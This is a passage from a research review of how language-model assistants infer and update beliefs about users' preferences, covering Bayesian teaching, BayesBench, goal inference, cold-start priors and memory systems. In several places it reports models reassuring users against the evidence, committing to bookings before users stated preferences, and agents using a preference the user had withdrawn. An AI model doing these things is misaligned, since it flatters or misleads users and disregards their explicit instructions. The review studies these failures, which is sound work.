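| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37% | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 38% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |

Five of the eight models gained three points or fewer over four more rounds of evidence. Llama 3 70B, the best of them, took five rounds to reach the accuracy the Bayesian Assistant had after one.

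The human figures come from 720 people who played the assistant for 48 of the simulated users. These people improved more than most of the models but also ended far below the Bayesian Assistant. When they had little evidence, they tended to fall back on a simple rule, such as recommending the cheapest flight. Van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026), two of the researchers, write in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* that the untuned models are prone to the same shortcut.

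The researchers then tried simple ways to improve Gemma 2 9B's recommendations. Asking it to reason step by step made no real difference, nor did describing the flights in numbers or extending the interaction to 30 rounds. The researchers also asked the model to rate the user's preference for each feature from 1 to 5, and had a program choose flights from those ratings. This raised accuracy from 37% to 48%, so the model had inferred something about the user that it wasn't using when it chose flights itself.

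When Gemma was also given the Bayesian Assistant's estimate of the user's preferences, written out in words, its direct recommendations were still right only 38% of the time, while the program working from Gemma's ratings was now right 62% of the time. Gemma therefore had trouble both inferring the preferences and applying them to three flights.

### Learning from a good guesser

Since prompting did not help, Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned three of the smaller models on 6,240 example conversations, ten for each simulated user, and compared two teachers. One was an oracle that knew the user's preferences and always recommended the right flight. The other was the Bayesian Assistant, which knew only what the user had chosen so far and was often wrong in the early rounds. They called training on its guesses "Bayesian teaching."

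Bayesian teaching worked better than oracle teaching, even though the Bayesian teacher made mistakes. After five rounds, Gemma 2 9B was right 76% of the time with Bayesian teaching and 61% with oracle teaching. The figures were 75% and 62% for Llama 3 8B, and 68% and 53% for Qwen 2.5 7B. All three models now improved from round to round. With either teacher, they also beat the human participants and every larger untuned model in the table, except that the oracle-taught Qwen did not beat Llama 3 70B.

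A likely reason is that the oracle's answers depend on information missing from the conversation. In the first round, the oracle might recommend a slow flight with two stops because it has access to the user's preference for long journeys. The model being trained has no evidence of that preference, so the example can't show it how to get from evidence to a recommendation. The Bayesian Assistant's guess depends only on choices that are also in the model's input. Over enough conversations, the model could learn the same thing from the oracle's answers, since the proportion of users who choose each flight is what Bayes' rule predicts. But a single oracle answer is a noisy sample of that proportion, while the Bayesian guess already reflects the average.

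The researchers tested two simpler explanations for Gemma's gain from training on the Bayesian Assistant. The first was that any mistakes in the training data help by stopping the model from memorising. When they made the oracle recommend a random wrong flight 40% of the time, roughly the Bayesian Assistant's error rate, Gemma's final accuracy was only 45%. The second was that the Bayesian Assistant passed on the useful fact that all 624 users were equally common. Gemma still reached 71% and 66% with teachers that started from two distorted priors, so the correct prior helped, but most of the gain didn't depend on it.

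Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, examined the internal workings of the same trained models. The Bayesian-taught Gemma made the same recommendation as the Bayesian Assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the oracle-taught one. The Bayesian-taught model disagreed mostly when the options were close, and it then tended to favour the Bayesian Assistant's second choice.

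They then trained linear probes, simple statistical models that read information from a network's internal activations, to recover each model's estimate of the user's preferences. They used these estimates in the exact calculation in place of the model's own final step. For the Bayesian-taught model, agreement with the Bayesian Assistant rose only from 84% to 86%, so the model was already using nearly all the information in its estimate. For the oracle-taught model, agreement rose from 69% to 78%, because the model had a worse estimate and also did not use all the information in it.

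In another test, the researchers overwrote part of each model's activations with the pattern for a different preference, such as a strong liking for cheap flights. They scored whether the recommendation changed when it should and stayed the same otherwise, weighting both cases equally. The Bayesian-taught model scored 0.77, while the oracle-taught model scored 0.52, about chance. This is good evidence that the Bayesian-taught model relies on its estimate of the user, though a score of 0.77 means other factors may also influence its recommendations.

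### From flights to hotels and shopping

The hope is that Bayesian teaching can train a model to update its beliefs on a task simple enough for an exact calculation, and that the model will then do the same on tasks where nobody can write one. The method would be of little use for flight recommendation alone, because the exact program is even better at it. Qiu and colleagues tested the flight-trained models on two other tasks without further training. The table gives their accuracy after five rounds.

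| Task and training | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, untuned | 37% | 41% | 36% |
| Hotels, oracle teaching on flights | 53% | 56% | 48% |
| Hotels, Bayesian teaching on flights | 66% | 65% | 59% |
| Web shopping, untuned | 54% | 59% | 43% |
| Web shopping, oracle teaching on flights | 61% | 63% | 66% |
| Web shopping, Bayesian teaching on flights | 73% | 70% | 69% |
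| Web shopping, trained on shopping itself | 84% | 82% | 81% |

The hotel task resembles the flight task, with four features (distance from the centre, price, rating and amenities) and the same 624 kinds of user. The shopping task is harder because it uses real products with titles and descriptions, and its users want things like a machine-washable shirt or a bed that is easy to assemble. Training only on flight examples improved Gemma's shopping score by 19 points, compared with 30 for training on shopping itself. The advantage over oracle teaching was smaller than on hotels, and for Qwen it was only three points.

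In all three tasks, the user picks from a short list, the assistant learns the right answer and the next list appears. A conversation in which the user explains, hesitates or changes the subject differs more from the training data than choosing shirts differs from choosing flights.

The researchers also recruited 500 people to play the user. Participants stated their preferences for each flight feature and then chose flights, but their choices matched those preferences only 60% of the time. The Bayesian Assistant and the Bayesian-taught models were less accurate with these participants than with simulated users. The untuned models were more accurate (about 60% for Gemma 2 9B, up from 37%), probably because most people have predictable tastes, such as preferring cheap flights. The untuned models did not improve from round to round, while the Bayesian-taught models did and ended up more accurate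 than the exact Bayesian Assistant.

The way the Bayesian Assistant treats evidence explains that last result. Its likelihoods are 0 or 1, so one inconsistent choice can eliminate the correct hypothesis. In a separate test with simulated users who sometimes chose at random, the Bayesian-taught Gemma also beat the Bayesian Assistant when between 10% and 60% of choices were noisy. Likelihoods between 0 and 1, like the 0.1 in the worked example, might well have closed the gap. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a user model that allows no errors than against exact calculation.

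### Inferring the user's type and predicting the next rating

In the flight task, untuned Gemma inferred more about the user than it used. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) measured inference and use separately and found the same split in a wider range of tasks. It borrows from 1960s psychology experiments in which people watched poker chips being drawn from one of two bags and said after each chip how likely each bag was to be the source. In the benchmark's four environments, the model estimates the bias of a coin, predicts a user's film ratings, judges who is at fault in a personal conflict, or assesses how urgently a patient needs care. The researchers present the evidence piece by piece and read the model's probabilities as it arrives.

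They tested seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. For ratings, they compared the model's probabilities with the exact ones using total variation distance:

TVD = ½ Σ |p(model) − p(exact)|

The sum runs over the possible outcomes. The distance is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when no outcome has a positive probability in both. In the worked example, the exact posterior was 0.08, 0.65 and 0.27. A model that updated to 0, 0.95 and 0.05 would be off by 0.08, 0.30 and 0.22, and the distance would be half the sum of these differences, or 0.30.

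The film environment has four types of user, built from real ratings in the MovieLens dataset. The model gets a description of how each type rates each film on average. It then sees 50 ratings from a new user, one at a time, and has to infer the user's type and predict their rating of one more film. The films have anonymous labels, so knowledge of cinema doesn't help. The table gives the average distance from the exact answer, multiplied by 100.

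| Model | User's type | Next rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Qwen 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 55.8 | 49.8 |
| Llama 8B | 61.9 | 39.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 51.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |
| Llama 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |

Models that were better at identifying the user's type were not better at predicting what the user would do. Llama 70B and Qwen 32B came closest on the type but were among the three furthest off on the rating. Llama 3B was the most accurate on the rating, although it was nearly the worst at identifying the type.

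The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the exact calculation used every type's full spread of ratings and the models had only the averages. The distance also penalizes overconfidence heavily. A model that puts nearly all its probability on four stars is far from a calculation that divides it among three, four and five, even if four is the best single guess. Measured in stars, the models' error mostly fell or levelled off as the ratings came in. But overconfidence is still a practical problem for a recommender, because it removes the reason to ask more questions.

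Adding a model's own best guess about the type to the rating question improved some models' predictions, though the gains were modest and uneven. Any improvement is notable because the guess contained only what the model had already inferred.

The coin environment shows the overconfidence most clearly. If every possible chance of heads is equally likely at the start, the exact estimate after t flips with n heads is (n + 1) / (t + 2). Fifteen heads in 20 flips give 16/22, or 73%. The smaller models' estimates tended to stay too close to 50%. The larger models distinguished the coins more clearly, but their estimates often moved too far towards 0% or 100% while the exact estimate stayed moderate.

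In the triage environment, a simulated patient reveals the symptoms of a real case over several messages, and the model assigns one of four levels of urgency. The patient may report accurately, exaggerate, play the symptoms down or insist on a self-diagnosis. A report of terrible pain should therefore count for less when it comes from a patient who exaggerates.

By the middle of the conversation, the strongest models gave the patient's true manner a probability of about 0.8, but their error about urgency stayed roughly flat. That error fell for several of the medium and large models when the question about urgency stated the manner they had inferred. Even with accurate patients, the models rated between 54% and 95% of urgent cases as emergencies. Overrating urgency is the safer mistake for a patient, but larger models also tended to rate cases that called for observation as routine.

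### When the model takes part in the conversation

An assistant that elicits preferences usually replies as it gathers evidence, and its replies become part of what it reads next. Samanta and colleagues used 100 posts from a Reddit forum, where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, to test whether this matters. In the passive version, the model read the facts in order. In the active version, another program played the poster and told the story in messages, and the model responded as an adviser. After each part, the researchers asked the model how likely it was that the forum had blamed the poster.

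The models gave the poster more benefit of the doubt when talking to them. The effect was strongest early on, when little of the evidence was relevant to who was to blame. Larger models corrected most of this bias as they received more facts, while smaller ones tended to stay biased. By the end, the active version had raised the error in cases where the forum blamed the poster and lowered it in the others. Average accuracy therefore hardly changed for most models, and a benchmark that reported only the final average would not have shown most of these effects.

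The way posters told the story had little effect on the verdict but visibly changed the replies. Posters who blamed themselves received reassurance, sometimes against the evidence. Llama 3B told one apologetic poster that they had done nothing wrong, although the forum found otherwise. That reassurance then stayed in the conversation as context for the later judgments. Posters who defended themselves received sympathy at the other party's expense.

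The triage environment showed a related loss. When patients reported accurately, five of the seven models gave the correct level of urgency a probability 0.05 to 0.17 lower after a conversation than after reading the same symptoms. The two largest models showed no clear difference. The simulated patient rewords the facts, so some of the gap may come from the wording rather than the exchange itself. Still, the comparison suggests a risk for any assistant that both chats with users and infers their tastes. If it agrees with a user that a stopover is no bother, it may later treat its own agreement as evidence of the user's preference.

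### Updates over long interactions

The flight task ends after five rounds, but people use real assistants for longer. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tracked belief updates over more rounds, though in games rather than conversations about preferences. In the simplest game, a language model repeatedly chose between two actions against an opponent of one of two types. The prompt stated how often each type took each action, so the model could infer the opponent's type from its moves, much as an assistant infers a user's type from their choices.

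After each round, the researchers calculated how much the odds between the two types should have changed (a factor of 8 in the worked example). They compared this with the change in the model's stated beliefs and in the beliefs that linear probes recovered from its activations. They tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B.

The models' internal beliefs were initially close to Bayes' rule, and closer than their stated beliefs, but they then drifted away from it. By round 10, the correlation between the actual and correct updates had fallen below half its initial value. In two more complicated games, a version of poker and a word game with a hidden impostor, this drop took only three turns. Llama's updates were about the right size at first but later became too small, so new evidence had too little effect on its beliefs.

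Llama's memory of the interaction was also uneven. At round 15, the opponent's first and most recent moves were the easiest for the probes to recover from Llama's activations, and the middle moves were the hardest. If the same holds for conversations, an assistant would be most likely to lose a preference that the user mentioned halfway through.

It is unclear how this fits with the overshooting in *BayesBench*. A model that reached a conclusion early and then hardly responded to contradicting evidence would show both patterns. But the coin and opponent tasks differ, and these experiments did not test any one model on both. An opponent's moves are also less informative than a user's statements. A traveller can repeat that they won't take night flights, whereas an opponent's twelfth move looks much like the eleventh.

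### Keeping the hypotheses in writing

In several of these experiments, a model did better when its estimate of the user was written down and its next step depended on that estimate. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) built this into training by teaching Llama 3.1 8B to imitate a Bayesian program that chooses its own questions. In the film task, the program asks a simulated user to compare ten pairs of films they have seen, infers how much the user cares about each of eight attributes, and recommends one unseen film.

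A model trained only on the program's questions and final recommendations picked the user's best unseen film 8.5% of the time. This rose to 34.5%, compared with 41% for the program itself, when the training examples also included the program's current estimate of the user's weights and, before the recommendation, a score for each candidate film. When the researchers applied an exact calculation to the answers the weaker model had collected, they recovered much of the program's success. This showed that the weaker model had gathered the right information and failed mainly at the arithmetic, which became manageable when the model was trained to write out the steps.

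The small trained model scored 90.0 on the benchmark's scale, where 100 means always recommending the best film. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest general model with a reported score, scored 84.3. But when Li and colleagues trained models on two of their three tasks (films, hidden logic circuits and word guessing), the models did no better on the third than without training. This is consistent with the transfer from flights to shopping, since flights and shirts are both described by features such as price and have far more in common than logic circuits and films.

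A developer can get some of the same benefit without training by having a program keep the list of hypotheses and show the model the relevant part at each turn. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called GOOD. The method is meant for tasks where, unlike in the flight task, nobody can list in advance everything a person might want. A user who starts with "buy cake ingredients" may later want a vanilla cake for 12 people, and then mention that it must contain no dairy. Earlier formal models of assistance assumed a fixed goal from a known set, whereas GOOD lets the set grow and shrink.

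After each exchange, the method goes through three steps:

1. A language model proposes new sets of goals, or refines old ones, in the light of the latest messages. It may include goals that the user has only implied.
2. It removes goals that have become unlikely or that the agent has already met.
3. It ranks the rest. The model compares them two at a time and says which fits the conversation better. A win earns two points and a loss costs two, with a smaller adjustment to both sides for a tie. The program passes a set of goals to the agent if it wins often enough and its record is consistent enough.

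The ranking models each set's unknown win rate with a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a proportion. If α is the points for wins and β the points for losses, the estimated rate is α / (α + β). A set that has won four comparisons and lost one has α = 8 and β = 2, so its estimated rate is 0.8. A set that has won 40 and lost 10 has the same estimated rate but much less uncertainty. The agent can still see sets that fall short and may ask about them.

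These win rates are not posteriors in the sense of the worked example, because two rival goals can both have a win rate of 0.8, while the probabilities of rival hypotheses can't add up to more than 1. BED-LLM's filter, which drops hypotheses that contradict earlier answers, is closer to Bayes' rule because it uses the probability of each answer under each hypothesis. GOOD only has a language model judge which goal looks more plausible, which language models tend to do more reliably than estimating those probabilities.

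When the list included a correct answer, the paired comparisons ranked one first every time in a test of 30 multiple-choice questions with 20 candidates each. Asking GPT-4.1 mini or GPT-5.4 mini directly for the most likely candidate, or for a probability for each, succeeded between 56% and 63% of the time. When the model had to generate the candidates itself, this advantage disappeared, and every method scored between 27% and 37%. Ranking can't identify a goal that isn't among the candidates, so the first of the three steps probably matters most in open conversation.

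Ma and colleagues also tested the whole method on grocery shopping, a household robot and programming, using simulated users and mostly language models as judges. In each area, at least one version of GOOD did as well as or better than an agent that read the full conversation, though it cost somewhat more to run. GOOD also scored much higher on whether a reader could trace each action to a goal. They acknowledge that the scoring guaranteed this, because the other agents showed no goals to trace. Still, listing goals is useful because a user who sees "no dairy" can confirm it or cross it out, which nobody can do with a pattern of activations.

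### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published results for the strongest models of late 2026 on the flight task or *BayesBench*. Tsvilodub and colleagues returned to the flight task in October 2026 but studied the same small models as before. The low scores in this section therefore come mostly from models from 2024 and 2025. Many of these models were small, and most answered without reasoning at length first.

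That last condition seems to matter a great deal. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tests belief updating in 20 Questions and in ProteinWorld, a task designed with scientific discovery in mind. Without reasoning, the models violated Bayes' rule in both. With the reasoning that newer models do by default, they came close to the exact posterior where it has a formula, and stayed consistent over ten pieces of evidence. When they could also run code, they handled cases without such a formula. A current model that reasons before recommending would probably score far above Gemma 2 9B's 37% on the flight task, particularly if it could write a short program to go through the 624 users.

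With real users, however, the likelihoods are not given, and a model can update only on evidence it receives before committing to a choice. In *PersonaChatBench* (2026), where assistants book trips for simulated travellers who reveal their preferences in conversation, GPT-5.5 committed to a flight in 19 of its 67 opening replies. Eleven of those flights were wrong, five were acceptable, and three were the best available. Most of the other models seldom did this, although GPT-5.6 Terra did so nine times and Kimi K3 eight. In one case, GPT-5.5 chose a $280 flight via Houston as the "cheapest plausible option" before the traveller had stated any preference, and the booking system did not let it change the choice later.

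## What the model assumes about new users and remembers about old ones

When GPT-5.5 chose the $280 flight via Houston, it was guessing about a traveller who had not yet stated a preference. An assistant has to start with some guess about every new user. It has plenty of information about a returning user, but some of it is out of date.

### Turning general knowledge into a prior

A business with existing customers can deal with a cold start by fitting a choice model to those customers' past choices and treating each new customer as typical at first. A new service has no past choices to fit, so the method in *Agentic-Priors* uses a language model's general knowledge of how people choose instead.

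The method has the model estimate a user's trade-offs in everyday terms. Asking for the user's weights directly would not work well, because utility has no natural unit and the model would have nothing to compare a weight of 4 with. For a survey of Swiss travellers, the prompt might describe a woman aged 39 to 54 who commutes in second class and pays her own fare. The model then estimates how many francs she would pay to save an hour of travel, and how much extra she would pay to take a train or a car instead of a proposed high-speed magnetic railway if all three took equally long and cost the same.

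Suppose the model answers that she would pay 30 francs to save an hour. If each franc of fare lowers her utility by 1, each minute of travel lowers it by 0.5. The method then scales these weights by how much fares and journey times typically vary among the options. If fares typically vary by 40 francs and times by 60 minutes, a typical difference in time is worth 30 francs, or three-quarters of a typical difference in fare, so the weights become −1 for fare and −0.75 for time. When the options have no usable prices, as in a credit-card survey with disguised terms, the model rates each feature from −100 to 100.

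The method centres a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1 on each of these weights, so the traveller's weight on time has about a two-thirds chance of lying between −1.75 and 0.25. This spread is wide enough for a few real choices to correct the guess. The researchers also tried using the model's own uncertainty estimates, but they had to widen its ranges about 16-fold before choices updated the prior as quickly as they updated the standard one.

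They tested the method on seven datasets with Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model, with its reasoning switched off. Six datasets came from surveys with hypothetical options, and the seventh, from London, recorded real trips. The table gives the percentage of choices that each method predicted correctly for 100 people per dataset, before seeing any of their other choices.

| Dataset | Uninformed prior | Model told only the task | Model also told about the person | Choice model fitted to hundreds of other people |
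|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss intercity travel | 26% | 56% | 63% | 70% |
| London trips | 22% | 47% | 62% | 78% |
| New cars, US | 34% | 57% | 52% | 64% |
| New cars, China | 36% | 45% | 44% | 50% |
| Petrol or electric car, US | 49% | 56% | 54% | 66% |
| Beer, US | 35% | 41% | 48% | 54% |
| Credit cards | 51% | 66% | 63% | 75% |

With the personal details, the prior beat an uninformed one by 5 to 40 percentage points. The two largest gains, on the Swiss and London data, are inflated because the uninformed prior did worse than chance there. Measured against random guessing, they would be about 28 and 37 points.

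The researchers fitted the choice model to surveys of increasing size to find how many users it needed to overtake the language model's prior. On a measure that penalises confident mistakes, it needed between about 6 and 40. On plain accuracy it needed about six at most, except for beer, where it needed about 65. A company that can survey 50 customers would therefore usually do better to survey them than to rely on the prior. The prior's lead over an uninformed one also shrinks quickly as the user makes choices. For London trips, electric cars and beer, a single observed choice closed the gap in accuracy.

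### Predicting a profile from a few answers

Preferences tend to go together, so data about other people can do more than describe the average person. *Cold-Start Personalization via Training-Free Priors from Structured World Models* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who ask what to do about a headache. A marathon runner might want ibuprofen before tomorrow's race, while a pregnant woman should avoid it and may not know that. A request like this can involve 20 to 30 kinds of preference, which is too many for the assistant to ask about, and any one user cares about two to four of them.

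Their method, PEP, first learns from complete profiles of other users which preferences occur together. One version sorts people into hidden types. Suppose two types are equally common. Of the first type, 90% want a casual tone and 80% want everyday examples. Of the second, 10% want a casual tone and 20% want everyday examples. Before any questions, a new user has a 50% chance of wanting examples. If the user asks for a casual tone, the probability that they belong to the first type rises to 90%. Without asking about examples, PEP can then raise the chance that the user wants them to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%.

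PEP asks five questions, chosen for their expected information gain or a simpler measure of uncertainty. It then predicts the user's whole profile and passes it to GPT-4.1, which writes the reply. Bose and colleagues tested it on medical, mathematical, social and common-sense problems, with 50 simulated users per problem. They scored replies on a scale where 0 is a reply written with no information about the user's preferences and 100 is a reply written from the user's true profile.

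PEP averaged 80.8, while a Llama 3.1 8B model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions averaged 68.5. The Llama model received a reward only for its final reply, which did not show whether each question had helped, and on the math problems it ended up asking every user the same questions. When two users answered a question differently, PEP gave them different next questions in 39% to 62% of cases.

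But a simpler method, which gives every user the population's average preferences without asking anything, scored between 72 and 82 depending on the type of problem. PEP's five questions added only 4 to 6 points. Choosing the questions well mattered even less, since PEP closed 24% of the gap between the average profile and the true one after five questions, compared with 21% when it picked them at random.

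For statistical reasons, Bose and colleagues also removed from the test any preference that three or fewer users cared about, and these are the preferences that such a prior is most likely to miss. The pregnant woman in their example has an unusual need with serious consequences. Most people who ask about headaches are not pregnant, so an assistant that relied on the average would probably suggest the wrong drug to her.

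### When the prior is a stereotype

Any prior based on a group will be wrong about some of its members. It becomes a stereotype when it exaggerates how much the group determines what a person wants, and language models do exaggerate this. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models the demographic details of real survey respondents and asked for each person's answers. They then measured how much of the variation in answers each detail explained:

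η² = variation between groups / total variation

The measure is 0 if the group reveals nothing about the answer and 1 if it determines the answer. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but up to about 67% among simulated ones. For attitudes to gender roles, they explained about 10% among real Americans and 60% to 69% among simulated ones. The larger models stereotyped at least as strongly as the smallest.

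The models also predicted people's answers no better than demographics alone. A lookup table of the most common answer among demographically similar people predicted individual Americans' answers as well as the best models did. On questions about values in 63 countries, it beat every model by 14 to 22 points when the models gave a single answer. The questions were about social attitudes, so the size of the error may not carry over to product choices. If it did, an assistant would infer a user's tastes with high confidence from a few personal details and would have little reason to ask about them.

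Other work has found that models understate differences between groups. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) compared pairs of groups whose real members disagreed strongly, with each group defined by up to four characteristics. Models playing members of the two groups often gave very similar answers. Both findings could be true if models overstate well-known divisions, such as the one between left and right, and miss those that people write about less.

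Models also describe some groups in less varied terms than others. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), this was true of nonbinary, Middle Eastern and Hispanic people, whose descriptions also contained more words that marked them as members of their group. Up to 10.5% of the self-descriptions for Hispanic people were not in English, compared with at most 0.8% for other racial groups. On opinion questions, however, the models' answers were closest to the real answers of Black respondents and furthest from those of White respondents, so a group that does badly on one measure may not do badly on another.

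*Agentic-Priors* shows how hard it can be to tell whether a prior fits one group worse than another. American and Chinese car buyers answered the same survey, and the language model's prior raised accuracy by 19 points for the Americans but only 7 for the Chinese. Much of this gap arose because the Chinese buyers' choices were harder to predict even with data from other Chinese buyers. But on the measure that penalises confident mistakes, the prior clearly helped for the American buyers and was slightly worse than no information for the Chinese buyers, though the difference for the Chinese buyers could be chance.

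Leaving out personal details is one precaution, and it may reduce accuracy only slightly. In the table above, these details clearly improved accuracy on three datasets, all of which recorded habits or circumstances, such as whether a Londoner had a driving licence or what beer someone usually bought. For credit cards, where the model received only age, gender and income, the details lowered accuracy by 3 points. The car surveys also recorded circumstances, but the details made no clear difference there.

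Another precaution is to let the user's behaviour quickly override assumptions based on their group. *Challenges and Solutions for Bandits in the Wild* (2026) tested recommenders on users grouped by faculty, where people in the same faculty could have opposite preferences. Systems that relied on the faculty label stopped improving. A system that considered several possible user types and updated their probabilities after feedback did better, as long as the earlier users it had learned from resembled the new ones.

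### Preferences as written rules

After a few months, the assistant's main source of information about a user's preferences is the user's history. Suppose a user living in Seattle mentions that she is setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. She buys a bottle of whisky for a friend's birthday. She used to ask for chess news every week, but has lost interest and tells the assistant to stop bringing it up. Later she orders a lamp, asks for a drink recommendation and wants something to read. The assistant's response to each request depends on how it interpreted the earlier events.

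According to *PersistBench* (2026), many assistants remember users by extracting short statements about them. ChatGPT does this after each message and Claude after each session. The simplest systems insert all of these statements into every later prompt. Other systems store passages of the conversation and retrieve those most similar to the new request. In both cases, the model has to work out again each time what the old material implies.

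CLIPR, the method in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, learns a user's preferences once and stores them as a short list of rules. It starts with about ten sample requests and possible responses, without labels showing which responses the user would prefer. A language model looks for differences between the responses that the conversation has not settled, such as whether a drink is hot or cold. It asks the user about them, stops when it judges that it has enough information, and writes rules such as "Always serve drinks cold" and "Avoid caffeinated drinks after lunch".

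CLIPR can change its rules after mistakes. It tracks how often the user accepts its decisions, and once it has some history, it considers asking another question only when accuracy falls unusually far below its past average. It adopts a proposed revision only if the revision does at least as well as the old rules on decisions the user has already judged. When a simulated user gave deliberately misleading answers, 8 of 33 proposed revisions passed this check.

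The researchers compared CLIPR with GATE, which makes each decision from the raw interview transcript, and with CIPHER, which learns from every correction. They averaged the results over Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-nano. Another Claude model played the user.

| Task | CLIPR | GATE | CIPHER (better version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen requests | 83% | 64% | 73% |
| Tidying a house | 48% | 34% | 44% |
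| Fetching objects | 67% | 60% | 58% |

CLIPR needed up to 96% fewer model calls than CIPHER. In a study with 30 people aged 18 to 30, it chose the preferred option 84% of the time in familiar kitchen situations, compared with 70% for GATE. In unfamiliar situations the two were nearly level, at 87% and 85%. The rules were in plain English, so participants could check them, and all but one agreed that the rules described their preferences accurately.

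CLIPR assumes, however, that preferences stay stable while the assistant is in use. Its corrections are meant to fix mistakes in the original interview, not to track changes of mind. The check on revisions could even harm the user who moved. Suppose she accepted 40 deliveries to Seattle and then rejected five after the move. A new rule to deliver everything to Portland would be right for 5 of the 45 past decisions and the old rule for 40, so CLIPR would keep sending parcels to Seattle.

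### Beliefs that can expire

Probability theory has a standard way to allow for change. Before the assistant takes in a new observation, it first spreads out its old belief to reflect the chance that the user has changed since:

new belief in z ∝ P(observation | z) × Σ P(z | z′) × old belief in z′

Here z is the user's present state, and the sum runs over possible earlier states z′. Suppose the assistant is 99% sure that the user lives in Seattle. The message about utilities in Portland is, say, 20 times as likely from someone who has moved as from someone who still lives in Seattle and is perhaps helping a relative. If the assistant treats the address as fixed, the message lowers its confidence in Seattle only to 83%. If it allows a 10% chance that she has moved since it last had evidence, its confidence starts at 89% and falls to 29%, so it concludes that she probably doesn't live there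 now.

*HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses this calculation as a guide but does not carry it out. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3.5 9B, to read the history and the current request and write a list of beliefs for the agent that will answer. Each entry in the list has a claim, the evidence for it, its scope and its status. Scope separates a standing preference from a one-off instruction, such as oat milk for a single delivery. A claim's status can be active, superseded by something newer, or retracted because the user asked the assistant to stop using it. A retracted claim may still be true, so it needs a different label from a superseded one.

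| Event | What an agent might infer from stored passages | What a belief store should contain |
|---|---|---|
| She sets up utilities in Portland | A search for her delivery address finds old orders to Seattle, so the lamp goes there | Lives in Portland, active. Lives in Seattle, superseded |
| She buys whisky for a friend | She bought whisky, so she likes it | The friend likes whisky. Scope: gifts for this friend |
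| She asks for no more chess | Dozens of messages mention chess, so she would enjoy a chess book | Interest in chess, retracted. Do not bring it up |

The system still keeps the raw history so that it can write a new list whenever the history or the request changes. An early misreading therefore doesn't have to become permanent.

Lu and colleagues tested the memory on two benchmarks, with two larger models as agents. PersonaMem-v2 has 5,000 multiple-choice questions about users whose preferences change or who ask the assistant to forget something. In *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), agents do tasks such as ordering deliveries and booking travel for 56 simulated users. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on PersonaMem-v2 and the average reward out of 1 on *VitaBench 2.0*.

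| Memory | Questions, Qwen3.5 397B | Questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Tasks, Qwen3.5 397B | Tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 27% | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Retrieved passages | 46% | 39% | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Written summary | 48% | 44% | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| HabitusMem | 54% | 48% | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Full history | 57% | 53% | 0.34 | 0.31 |

HabitusMem beat every other compact memory, and it gave the agent about one-sixtieth as much text as the full history. The full history was still better for multiple-choice questions, but HabitusMem was better when agents had to write an answer without options, perhaps because agents could use the options to tell which preference to look for.

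The results support writing short memories for a particular request more than they support belief revision. When the researchers hid the request from the memory writer, accuracy fell to about 40% and 34%. Removing the evidence, scope and status labels lowered accuracy by only 1 to 2 points. Leaving out the training in belief revision raised accuracy by less than a point with one agent and lowered it by about a point with the other.

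Lu and colleagues also ran small tests that closely match the three events in the example, with ten topics for each. When a newer preference had replaced an old one, each agent answered correctly nine times out of ten. When the user had withdrawn a preference, one agent succeeded once and the other twice. The writer had marked the withdrawal in all ten memories, but both agents usually used the preference despite the instruction not to. In the gift tests, one agent got no answers right and the other got one, but those users had said that they liked the item themselves, so the answer marked wrong was often reasonable.

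Retraction is also awkward because someone who asks an assistant to forget something may expect it to be deleted. In one of the published cases, a user asked the assistant to forget their love of modernist architecture, and the memory recorded both the request and the preference. Keeping both helped the agent recognise and reject three paraphrases of the preference.

### Noticing that a preference has changed

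*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice changes that users never announce. In some of its 400 scenarios, a new fact directly replaces an old one, as in the move from Seattle to Portland. In others, the model must infer the change from a different fact. For example, if a user who cycles to work breaks a leg, the assistant should realise that the commute has changed too. For each scenario, the researchers asked whether the old fact still held, asked a question that wrongly assumed it did, and made an ordinary request that depended on the new fact.

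The table gives success rates for the best general model, for GPT-5.4 and for CUPMEM, the researchers' own memory system, which runs on the much weaker GPT-4o-mini.

| Change and test | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | CUPMEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: asked about the old fact | 92% | 35% | 91% |
| Direct: question assumes the old fact | 30% | 2% | 78% |
| Direct: ordinary request | 71% | 29% | 32% |
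| Inferred: asked about the old fact | 69% | 9% | 89% |
| Inferred: question assumes the old fact | 14% | 2% | 75% |
| Inferred: ordinary request | 55% | 17% | 43% |
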